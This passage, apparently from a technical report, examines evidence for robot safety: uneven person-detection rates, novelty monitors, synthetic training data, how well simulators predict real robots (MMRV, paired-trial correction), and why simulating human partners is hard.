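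### Detectors that miss some people more than others

Much of the evidence on uneven detection comes from road traffic, where large data sets exist. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 leading detectors of the time missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight later deep-learning detectors on four data sets and found that the share of children missed was still about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. The overall gap between women and men was 1.2 points, although it widened at night.

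The average gap between people with dark and light skin was 0.4 points, but that figure comes from a single American data set. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in the three European sets because those sets showed too few people with dark skin. Poor coverage can thus prevent researchers from measuring a disparity that it might cause.

Posture also affects how reliably detectors find people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. At one setting, the most accurate detector missed 5.6% of people, and its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose right knee was hidden than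 for those whose knee was visible. A similar problem is plausible in factories, where workbenches often hide people's knees, though the same figures may not apply there.

Rarity does not seem to explain every gap, so the natural remedy of adding more examples of the group that fares worst may not always be enough. About three quarters of the pedestrians in that study had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. However, the detectors were trained on other data sets, where the proportions may differ. The most accurate detector also had the smallest disparities, which is some evidence that better models can help everyone.

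There is less evidence on wheelchair users. The older Mobility Aids data set contains over 17,000 images, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that all of them come from indoor settings such as hospitals and laboratories. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and distinguished nine categories, including people pushing an occupied wheelchair. In the newest comparison, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (November 2026), every model recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones. That test measured whether models identified the type of wheelchair, not whether they detected the person in it, and it included only 47 images of powered wheelchairs.

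Most of these images show people from roughly street level, which leaves another gap in coverage when a sensor is mounted elsewhere. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) describes how researchers adapted existing models to detect workers from a laser scanner above them, using their own labelled scans from the site. The paper reports results separately for different distances to show how far away detection works.

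### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Since no list of conditions is complete, engineers can add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data and slows the robot down. The detector's own confidence is a poor basis for this. A typical classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the only classes are "hand" and "carton", and an unfamiliar prosthetic hand scores 1 for hand and 5 for carton. Softmax, the standard conversion, turns this into 98% carton, because it divides the full 100% between the two classes and assigns nothing to "neither". *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* warns of this overconfidence with unfamiliar mobility aids.

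Some better monitors measure how far the network's internal description of an image lies from those of the training images. Others run several separately trained detectors and check whether they disagree. Each method yields a number, and an engineer has to choose the threshold above which the arm slows. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary handovers, the arm will slow unnecessarily 20 times in a shift of 2,000 handovers. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more of the unusual images.

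Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous mistakes overlap only partly. A new carton design may trigger the monitor even though the detector handles it correctly. A black glove against a black tray may look almost identical to an empty tray, which appears thousands of times in the training set, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor must also act quickly, because when the hand and arm are approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second, every extra 0.1 seconds of checking requires another 26 centimetres of separation.

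Such a monitor is also hard to test. To measure how many unfamiliar objects it detects, the firm has to collect some, and it will collect the ones that somebody thought of. A good result on prosthetic hands and oven gloves would be encouraging, but it would not give a detection rate for the unanticipated objects the robot meets later. A monitor can reduce the harm from gaps in the training data, but having one doesn't justify leaving out known conditions.

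### Filling gaps with synthetic scenes

Synthetic data can address both the shortage of accident data and the cost of labelling. Engineers can simulate collisions without endangering anyone, and the program that generates a scene can also label each point with the object it belongs to.

In *Enhancing Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mohammadi Amin, Caldwell and van de Venn (2025) simulated 300 scenes of people and robots as point clouds, the sets of positions in space that laser scanners measure. They trained a network to label each point as part of a person, a robot, the floor or another class. The network labelled 98.9% of points correctly in simulation but only 45% in real scans. After further training on 25 real scans, its accuracy rose to about 97.7% on 81 other real scans.

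This is strong evidence that a little real data can repair a model trained on synthetic data, at least for places similar to where the real data was collected. The real scans came from laboratory set-ups, so the result does not show how well the network would perform in an unfamiliar factory. To measure how much the synthetic scenes contributed, researchers would need to compare this network with one trained on the 25 real scans alone.

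Overall accuracy is a weak measure of safety here, because floors and walls contribute many of the points. A simpler network in the same comparison labelled 93% of points correctly, but its overlap score for people was only 0.70, compared with 0.94 for the new network. The simulator could not produce scans of moving objects, so Mohammadi Amin and colleagues used a humanoid object in place of a real person. If that object has no gloves, tools or loose sleeves, generating more scenes with it will not add them to the training data. The computer-generated hand images that did worse than the much smaller HAGS set had a similar weakness.

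### Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

There is good evidence that a firm needs less data if it starts from a model that someone else has already trained on a huge mixture of robots, objects and places. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a pretrained model matched single-task training while using a third to a fifth of the task data, and that its advantage grew when conditions changed. In another experiment the survey describes, four people collected enough demonstrations in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks, with unseen objects in new environments.

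Variety in the data seems to matter more than quantity. In that experiment, performance kept improving with the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same environment eventually stopped helping. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that a variety of scenes improved robustness more than a variety of skills. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes a method for estimating which factors most need more data, which would let a firm focus on lighting or gloves as needed.

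But the pretrained model gave mixed results without further training on the task, according to *Physical AI*. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth and precision are largely separate, so a policy can handle many new objects while its physical accuracy is still limited by the demonstrations of the skill itself. A robot that has to stop a few centimetres short of a hand needs both breadth and precision.

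Song and colleagues point out that the large robot data sets also generally show a robot working alone, with no people present. They took two pretrained models and trained each further on about 200 demonstrations per task, either with a person present or without one. In the shared-workspace tasks, the versions trained without a person collided more. Of the versions trained with a person, one drew back in all 92 conflicts over space, while the other failed to do so in about eight of 110. Including a person in the training data made a large difference, but it did not make both models equally safe. Even 92 successes out of 92 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

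Pretraining on data recorded with people present helps a model learn new tasks. After pretraining on other HABIT tasks, one model needed only 50 demonstrations of waste sorting to match its earlier performance with 200. A firm could therefore save a good deal of work by choosing a model pretrained on such data.

Pretraining reduces the data needed for training, but much less the data needed for testing. A pretrained detector might learn to recognise black gloves from 50 images, but the firm would still need thousands of images of gloved hands to estimate the detector's miss rate precisely.

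## How well a simulator predicts the real robot

Good data can show how the detector handles the images it receives, but not how the whole arm behaves around a person. To assess the arm's behaviour, the firm at the packing station relies mainly on its 100,000 simulated handovers, none of which ended in a fast contact. Simulated runs are cheap and can't injure anyone, but they are evidence about the warehouse only if the simulator predicts what the real arm does there.

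### Where the reality gap comes from

The reality gap is the difference between what a robot does in simulation and what it does in the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly for differences between the two environments, and calls the resulting difference in a policy's average score the performance gap. A large difference in environment can have little effect on performance. The arm may work just as well if the simulated warehouse has the wrong floor colour, but a simulation that leaves out the 0.15-second delay in the camera's cable could miss a collision that would happen in the real warehouse.

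Contact is especially hard to simulate. Materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To keep the calculation fast, simulators usually reduce contact to a few points and model it with simple springs or a basic friction rule. A simulated gripper may therefore keep hold of a cardboard sleeve that would buckle and slip in reality. The same simplifications affect the force calculated when the robot hits a person's hand.

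Even a good physical model needs the right values for mass, friction and stiffness. Some of these are hard to measure, and some change as the robot wears or warms up. Simulators also rarely include the weakening of a mobile robot's motors as its battery drains. Simulators advance time in small steps, so minor errors can build up over a long task.

Sensors add noise and delay, and appearance can strongly affect a policy that works from camera images. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that one policy never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded in 29% of attempts when they recoloured the arm to match the real one.

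Training in simulation can widen the gap between simulation and reality, because a policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a fast gripper can pass through the corner of a simulated carton between two time steps. Reinforcement learning would favour that shortcut, and the real arm would hit the carton. Simulated people also cause errors because they usually follow preset motions.

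### Ways to narrow it

Engineers can adjust the simulator until it reproduces the real robot's recorded behaviour, a method called system identification. Li and colleagues did this for SIMPLER, their set of simulated environments for testing policies trained on real robots. They sent the commands from recordings of a real arm to the simulated arm, then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that kept the simulated arm's gripper closest to the recorded path. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the real arm had picked up, but after tuning it grasped the can.

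To make the simulation look like the real room, Li and colleagues placed a photograph of the room behind the simulated objects and projected photographed textures onto them. In domain randomisation, engineers instead vary the lighting, colours or friction widely during training, hoping the policy will cope with the real values too. Li and colleagues also tried randomisation for testing, by averaging a policy's results over many altered scenes, but this predicted real performance less well than matching one scene carefully.

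A firm can also mix simulated and real training data. A little real data can help a lot, as Mohammadi Amin and colleagues found when they added 25 real scans to a synthetic training set that had worked poorly on its own. The firm can also simplify the policy's inputs. If the packing arm's policy receives the position of a hand instead of an image, the simulator doesn't need to draw a realistic glove. But it still needs to reproduce the detector's mistakes, because otherwise the policy will always receive the correct position of every hand in simulation.

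Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the remaining differences. This is encouraging for building a working robot, but anyone who uses the simulator as evidence of safety also has to know how far to trust its results.

### Realism and predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well results in a simulator predict results on the real robot. Making a simulator more realistic often improves its predictions, but not always. In one experiment with SIMPLER, three policies opened and closed drawers. When the simulator's visuals weren't matched to the real scene, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points. Matching the textures of the drawer and the arm, but not the background, increased the difference to 33 points. Matching all three reduced it to 14. Li and colleagues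 suspect that a scene whose parts don't match each other can confuse a policy more than a uniformly artificial scene does.

A simulator's predictive validity has to be established for a particular question, such as which of two policies is better, how often a policy succeeds, or how often it hits someone. At the packing station, a simulator with realistic-looking cardboard but no camera delay would predict fast contacts poorly. One that drew the arm and the hand as grey blocks but had the right delay and braking time could predict them much better, provided the engineers modelled the detector's misses separately. However, that simulator would be useless for finding out whether the detector can see a black glove.

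### Correlation and rank violation

The direct way to measure predictive validity is to run several policies both in simulation and on the real robot, then compare their scores. The usual summary is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on an upward-sloping line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

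Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) alongside SIMPLER because they saw two weaknesses in using correlation alone. A simulator can rank every policy correctly and still have a lower correlation because the relationship between simulated and real success rates is curved. And if all the policies perform about equally well in reality, small amounts of noise can change the correlation drastically. For two policies *i* and *j* with real success rates *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the violation is |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order and zero if it ranks them correctly. The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of each policy's largest violation.

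Suppose a firm tests three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The simulator correctly ranks A first but reverses B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. The MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.07, and the correlation is 0.88. If C's real success rate had been 0.59, the same reversal would give an MMRV of only 0.007, because confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same in both cases.

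Neither measure detects a simulator that is too optimistic by a constant amount. If the simulated scores were 1.00, 0.70 and 0.60, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and the MMRV a perfect 0, but the simulator would show policy A never failing, when in reality it fails one time in ten.

On three tasks with six policies, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average correlation of 0.92. Li and colleagues compared this with a test that needs no simulator and measures how closely a policy's actions match those in held-out human demonstrations. That test did much worse, with an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.31. A policy can apparently imitate recorded actions closely and still do badly once its own small errors start to change what happens next.

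The researchers also used the simulator to make a new prediction. In simulation, one policy was much more sensitive than another to the arm's colour. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the same policy's performance fell more. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the weakness appeared in simulation before anyone tested for it on the robot.

### What recent tests found

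A simulator that predicts the real robot well in one test may not do so for new policies or a new room. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a later study that compared five policies in three simulators with 1,115 real trials and found that SIMPLER's ranking of the policies agreed only weakly with their ranking on the real robot.

SO-101 Bench uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular real set-up, for a cheap 3D-printed arm that moves household objects. Hickok ran five policies on the same 45 layouts in the twin and on the real arm. None had been trained on real data from that set-up. Four were learned policies. The fifth was an agent in which a language model wrote code for planning and for placing objects, and called one of the learned policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp them.

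| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked the five policies in the same order as the real robot tests, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was zero. A random ranking would match once in 120 times. But with only five policies and 45 layouts, the 95% confidence interval for the MMRV extended to 0.169. The simulator also overestimated the absolute success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points, and the errors were uneven, so subtracting a fixed amount from each score would not have corrected them.

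Part of this difference may come from how familiar the scenes were. The policies had trained in the twin, and the simulated test used its standard setting, but the real arm stood in a room that did not appear in the training data. Eighteen of the 40 objects had also appeared in training. The comparison therefore combines simulator errors with the effect of moving to a new place. A firm planning to install a robot needs to know about both, but they call for different remedies.

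In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods that learn partly from videos of people, on four tasks ranging from placing a mug on a plate to putting a ring on a peg. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.89 and the MMRV was 0.06. However, for each method and task, they trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and another with real ones. The result is therefore evidence that simulation can show which method works better, but only indirect evidence about how any particular trained policy will behave.

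Large differences in difficulty between tasks can also inflate the correlation between simulated and real results, because any simulator that distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones will show some correlation. In the main simulated results, the best method succeeded in 82% of attempts at placing the mug, while two methods never managed to put three toys in a box. The simulated scenes were also reconstructions of the real workspaces used for the tasks, so the experiment does not test the simulator's predictions for other places.

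Hickok made a similar comparison, with one policy trained and tested on the real arm and another trained and tested in the twin. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Here, though, the simulated policy did worse, succeeding in 45% of episodes against 61%, and it had trained on about half as much data. Because the policies differed as well as the settings, the gap is weak evidence of whether the simulator overestimates success on the real robot.

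Engineers can also train a video model to act as the simulator. The model generates the next few images from the preceding ones and the robot's action. The policy takes these images as input and outputs the next action, and the cycle repeats. This avoids building every simulated object by hand, but the model may be accurate only in situations similar to those in its training data.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. They tested it on scenes from RoboArena, a separate benchmark that uses the same robot set-up. Starting from the first images of real RoboArena trials, they generated 4,186 videos of eight policies, and a vision-language model scored each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard. This is strong evidence that the model can rank policies in scenes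 that were not in its training data, at least with a familiar type of robot.

Scores from a video model are much weaker evidence of a policy's absolute performance than of how it compares with other policies. When Jeon and colleagues counted successes instead of using a 0-to-5 scale, the correlation fell to 0.90. The scale gives partial credit when the video model itself goes wrong, so a video in which the object vanishes as the gripper touches it can still receive a 3. This is fair when comparing policies, since the policy did not cause the error, but it is a serious problem for a safety test because the tester needs to know what happens at the moment of contact. Hickok also cites a 2026 study in which released video models often predicted success when the real robot had failed.

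Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft cabin, a nuclear facility and a disaster site. The new scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the original leaderboard, which means the simulated ranking stayed nearly the same when the scenery changed. But nobody ran the robots in those places, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would be right in a real nuclear facility.

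*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project that trained a separate video model for each task, using about 600 recorded episodes that took one person roughly six hours to collect. The researchers tested four kinds of policy at different stages of training on four tasks, including threading a rope through clips and sweeping up small pieces. Simulated and real scores had a strong positive correlation on every task. The absolute scores were also fairly close, although the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones on three tasks.

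The test conditions were favourable, because the 20 starting arrangements for each task came from the simulator's own training distribution. The experiment shows that the simulator can reproduce familiar situations, but not how it would handle a new object or an unusual arrangement. Twenty trials are also too few to measure a small bias. If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%.

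All four projects give good support for using simulation to choose between policies, but none establishes that a firm can quote a simulated success rate as the real one.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

If a simulator is biased, a firm can measure the bias and subtract it from the simulated results. To measure it, the firm runs paired trials, testing the same situation once in simulation and once on the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical method called SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

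The tester first defines the range of situations that the result should apply to, for instance the objects that the robot will pick up and where they may lie. The tester then draws situations at random from that range and builds a simulated version of each. The policy attempts a small number, *n*, of these on the real robot as well as in simulation, and a larger number, *N*, in simulation alone. In the simplest version, the estimate of average real performance is

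estimate = (1/*n*) Σ(*Y*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ*T*ⱼ

Here *Y*ᵢ is the real score in paired trial *i*, *S*ᵢ is the simulated score in the same situation, and *T*ⱼ is the score in further simulation *j*. The first term measures the simulator's error, and the second is the uncorrected average score from the further simulations.

Suppose a policy scores 0.70 on average in the real paired trials and 0.80 in simulations of the same cases, so the simulator overestimates the score by 0.10. If the policy averages 0.82 over 1,000 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.10, or 0.72. Badithela and colleagues' preferred version averages the paired simulations together with the 1,000 further ones. With 60 pairs, this would change the estimate only slightly, but it usually gives a narrower confidence interval.

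Once *N* is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired trials, so adding more simulations does not shrink the interval towards zero. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the difference *Y* − *S* varies from one trial to the next, and the method helps only if this difference varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − *r*) times that of the real scores, where *r* is the correlation between paired scores, so the method helps only if *r* is above 0.5.

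In the experiments, a real arm picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and each calculation used 60 paired trials drawn from the results. To make the pairs match better, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the real and simulated trials and averaged many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. For a policy that had learned only to pick up a tomato, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. SureSim reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting an equally narrow interval from real trials alone would have taken about 80 trials instead of 60, so SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

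The saving disappeared in a third experiment, which used the same general policy and simulator but left out the hardest of the four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than the real trials alone. The simulator's results evidently reflected the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but did not predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail.

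The correction also depends on drawing the paired cases and the extra simulations from the same range of situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took their extra simulated objects from an existing library and removed types that had no real counterpart. If a firm paired only slow, tidy handovers and then simulated thousands of sudden grabs, it would be correcting the results for the grabs with an error measured on the handovers.

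### Why average success says little about collisions

Suppose the firm is choosing between two policies for the packing arm. The bold policy completes 97% of handovers but makes a fast contact once in 1,000 handovers. The cautious policy backs away more readily, so it completes only 94% but makes a fast contact once in 100,000. A simulator that reproduces both success rates exactly but never produces a fast contact would have an MMRV of zero. Based on that simulator, the firm would choose the bold policy. At 2,000 handovers a shift, its packers would then suffer about two fast contacts every shift, compared with one every 50 shifts under the cautious policy.

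Even a more careful comparison of average success rates would not reveal an error in the simulator's braking delay. Fast contacts account for at most 0.1 percentage points of the bold policy's failure rate, while the sampling error on a 97% success rate measured over 1,000 real trials is about half a point. Most failures are dropped parts and fumbled grasps, which a simulator can predict correctly even if its braking delay is wrong.

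SureSim can't correct a simulated collision rate if the paired trials contain no collisions, because the real-minus-simulated difference is then zero in every pair and the estimate equals the simulated rate. A valid confidence interval would still be wide, since 60 real trials without a collision are compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

The simulator in SO-101 Bench ranked policies perfectly but missed a problem with unwanted contact. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. The displaced bin put nobody in danger, but the error concerned what happens when a robot bumps into something, and the policy ranking did not reveal it.

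Testers can learn more from paired trials if they record quantities that change before anything goes wrong, such as the smallest distance between the arm and a hand, or when braking starts. At the packing station, an engineer could push a dummy hand into the zone at full speed. The simulated arm would start to brake after 0.1 seconds and the real one after 0.25. A few such trials would reveal that the simulator leaves out the cable delay.

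### Running simulated failures on a real track

Another check is to test whether the dangerous cases a simulator finds are also dangerous in reality. In an early example with driverless cars, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital twin of a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction as a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

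Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to repeat with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. They did 23 runs in total across the seven cases.

| Result in simulation | Real runs | Unsafe real runs |
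|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. The simulator was therefore useful for finding real failures. Finding them by testing random cases on the track would have been slow, because setting up the equipment alone took eight people half a day.

Individual distances were much less reliable. In the case that was predicted to be safe but proved unsafe, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. When another case was repeated, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. Some of the variation arose because staff had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulated laser scanner may also have produced fewer points than the real one, and the driving software ran on different computers in the two settings. Even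 five identical simulations gave slightly different paths. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

Although 14 of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, a simulator that passes nearly every situation can still miss more failures than it finds. Suppose it flags 20 of 1,000 situations as unsafe. At the rates found on the track, about 12 of those 20 would really be unsafe, but so would about 65 of the 980 it passed. The estimate of 65 is very uncertain, because it depends on a single run and most of the safe cases were chosen to be close to failure.

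Hickok's paired episodes allow a similar comparison for a robot arm in 2026, although failure there means failing the task, not endangering someone. The published counts cover 225 pairs. Of the 99 episodes that failed in simulation, 89 (90%) also failed on the real arm. Of the 126 that succeeded in simulation, only 69 (55%) also succeeded on the real arm. Failures in that simulator were therefore much better predictors of real results than successes were.

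The firm at the packing station could likewise search its simulator for handovers that end badly, then repeat them on the real arm with a dummy hand. It should also repeat a random sample of the handovers that went well in simulation, since that is the only way to find out how often the simulator misses a failure. However, a dummy may not react as a person would. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, the dummy pedestrian moved along a fixed straight line whatever the car did, while a real person might have stopped, jumped back or run.

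## Why people are the hardest part to simulate

A packer's behaviour is harder to measure than a cable delay because people watch a robot, learn how it behaves and adjust to it. A simulated person, the simulator's model of a human partner, can therefore be accurate for one version of the robot and wrong for the next. The cable delay stays the same from day to day, whichever policy controls the arm, so an engineer who left it out of the simulator can measure it on the real arm and add it.

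### The robot changes how people move

Let *u* be what a person does next, *h* the situation (the recent movements of the person and the arm) and π the robot's policy. The probability that people do *u* when they work with a robot that follows π is

P(*u* | π) = Σₕ P(*u* | *h*, π) × P(*h* | π)

The bar means "given", and the sum runs over all possible situations. The policy, π, appears twice on the right. P(*h* | π) is how often each situation comes up, and almost any change in the robot's behaviour alters it. P(*u* | *h*, π) is how people react in that situation, which can change more slowly as they learn what to expect. Recordings made with one policy measure both quantities for that policy only.

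Suppose the firm raises the packing arm's top speed from 1 to 1.2 metres per second. Parts now arrive while packers are still closing the previous carton, which rarely happened before, and some packers snatch the part to catch up. After a few weeks, they also start reaching when they hear the sound the gripper makes just before it lets go. The recordings made with the slower arm contain little of either habit.

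The formula for the failure rate in use multiplied each kind of case's share of the work by its failure rate. Some of those shares depend on the robot. If 2% of handovers with the old arm began with an early grab, and one early grab in 1,000 ended in a fast contact, then 2,000 handovers a shift would lead to one fast contact every 25 shifts. If the faster arm raised early grabs to 10% of handovers, there would be a fast contact every five shifts, even if each early grab were no more likely to end in one. A simulation with a packer based on the old recordings would still predict one every 25 shifts.

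The engineers would know to recalculate the distance at which the arm has to slow down. With the same brakes, slowing from 1.2 to 0.25 metres per second takes about 0.32 seconds, and the distance comes to 1.07 metres, which they round up to 1.1. But they would still be using a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second, which came from packers who worked with the slower arm. If hurried packers reach at 2 metres per second, the arm will still be moving at about 0.36 metres per second, above the safe limit, when it meets the hand. Packers might instead find the faster arm unnerving and hang back, which would make contacts rarer. The firm can't tell from the old recordings which will happen.

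In *CARE*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built this dependence into the controller of a robot that carries a load while a person leads the way. For each movement the robot might make, the controller predicts whether the person would walk on, slow down, wait or resume, then compares the combined results. They tested it on 300 simulated trips with a hazard that the person could cross but the robot had to go around. When the controller used a single prediction of the person for all the robot's options, the person waited an average of 0.81 seconds. With a separate prediction for each option, the wait fell to 0.38 seconds, while the success rate hardly changed, from 97.7% to 98.7%.

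The person in those trips was a program the researchers had written to react to the robot, so the result shows that predicting reactions helps if people react in roughly that way. The only physical test was a single demonstration. The paper also points out that people react to the movement a robot makes, which may differ from the one its policy proposed. This matters for any simulator. If the conventional safety layer slows the packing arm, for example, a simulator without that layer will show packers reacting to movements that real packers never see.

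### Scripts, recordings, generated movement, robots and headsets

The simplest simulated person follows a script. An engineer writes a path for the packer's hand, perhaps with some random variation in speed, and the hand follows it whatever the robot arm does, like the dummy pedestrian in track tests of driverless cars. A script can include reactions, such as pulling back when the robot arm comes within 30 centimetres, but these are the engineer's guesses about how people react, and the simulation can't be used to check them.

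Recordings of real people contain hesitations, fumbles and natural timing that few engineers would think to write into a simulation. Christen (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers*, replayed recorded hand movements in a physics simulator to train a robot to take objects from people. The robot did better than earlier learning-based systems in simulation and in reality. However, a replayed hand can't respond to the robot. If the simulated arm arrives half a second early, the hand still follows its recorded path. Recordings are also scarce. Christen notes that existing data sets of hands moving objects contain fewer than 1,000 sequences.

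A model can generate new human movements to make up for the shortage of recorded ones. Christen used one to train the robot on 100 times as many objects, and it became better at grasping unfamiliar objects in simulation. In a qualitative study, users couldn't distinguish policies trained on generated movements from policies trained on recorded ones. That is encouraging for training but weak evidence about safety, because two policies can feel the same to users even if one of them hits somebody once in 1,000 handovers. A generator also tends to produce movements like those in its training data, so it may produce many ordinary reaches and hardly any stumbles. The simulated person will react to the robot only if the generator's designers built that in, and to do that well they need recordings of people reacting to robots.

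A second simulated robot can take the place of the human partner. In *MATE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered pairs of simulated humanoid robots through shared tasks, such as passing a bottle or pushing a hospital bed. A person made the partner's decisions, with natural pauses and corrections, but the partner had no skin that could bruise, and its reach, strength and top speed were those of a robot.

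A headset can also put a real person in front of a virtual arm. This is the only one of these stand-ins in which a human body reacts live to the robot. In *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019) used such reactions to train a robot arm. A person and the arm reached for similar objects in the same space. The arm tried several variations of its path, scored each one partly by how long the person took to respond, and shifted towards the paths with better scores. A replayed recording would not have worked, because the person had to react to each new path. The researchers evaluated the method with an arm in virtual reality and with a real one.

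People behave differently in virtual reality, partly because a collision with the robot can't hurt them. A packer may reach past a virtual arm to save a second, and someone who has put a hand through the arm without feeling anything has learned that contact is harmless. Other people may be more cautious than usual because the headset hides the edge of the bench. Without special hardware, people also don't feel the weight of the part or the pull of the gripper. These errors can make the robot look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so the firm can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

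The firm could check how much this matters by having the same packers work with the real arm and a virtual copy, both moving at 0.25 metres per second, and comparing how close they let each one come. This test is safe only at speeds where being hit does no harm, so it doesn't show how people would behave around the real arm at full speed.

### When the person moves an arm

*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between simulated and real people in robot-assisted personal care. It describes a system that builds a simulated care scene from a written request, such as a request to scratch someone's forearm. AI models choose the person's body and posture, position the person and the robot, and write the robot's movements, while other models check each step. The researchers trained policies for two tasks, each on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different bodies,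 then tested them on 12 volunteers without further training.

In the bathing task, the robot wiped the participant's back and the backs of their legs with a towel, and its score was the share of 15 Velcro squares it removed. In the scratching task, it made three passes along the forearm, and its score was the share of five markers it touched. In half of these trials, the participant moved the arm once during the second pass, by as much as they liked.

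| Task | Completion with real people | Completion in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 80% | 86% |
| Scratching, arm still | 79% | 92% |
| Scratching, arm moved | 63% | 92% |

The simulator predicted that moving the arm would not change average completion, but with real people completion fell by 16 percentage points. With twelve participants, the real figure of 63% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. That is still well below the simulated 92%, so the simulator was too optimistic here. For bathing, the gap of six points is within the uncertainty, so the sample is too small to show that the simulator was wrong.

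Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A real marker counted only if the robot touched it, while a simulated one counted if the tool passed within 2 centimetres. Because the simulated arm also moved only about 2 to 3 centimetres, a policy that ignored the movement and kept following the arm's old position could still have been credited with many of the simulated targets. Real participants chose how far to move and may have moved further.

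The policies had also never practised on anyone who moved. Wang and colleagues say that their simulator can produce moving people but that they didn't use this in training, so the result might improve considerably if they did. Contact is a separate weakness. Simulating soft bodies would have needed more computing power than the researchers had, and the policies received no information about force. A completion score doesn't show how hard the robot pressed on someone's back. (The participants were also all between 18 and 35, although many of the people who need help with washing are much older.)

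### When the person gets in the way

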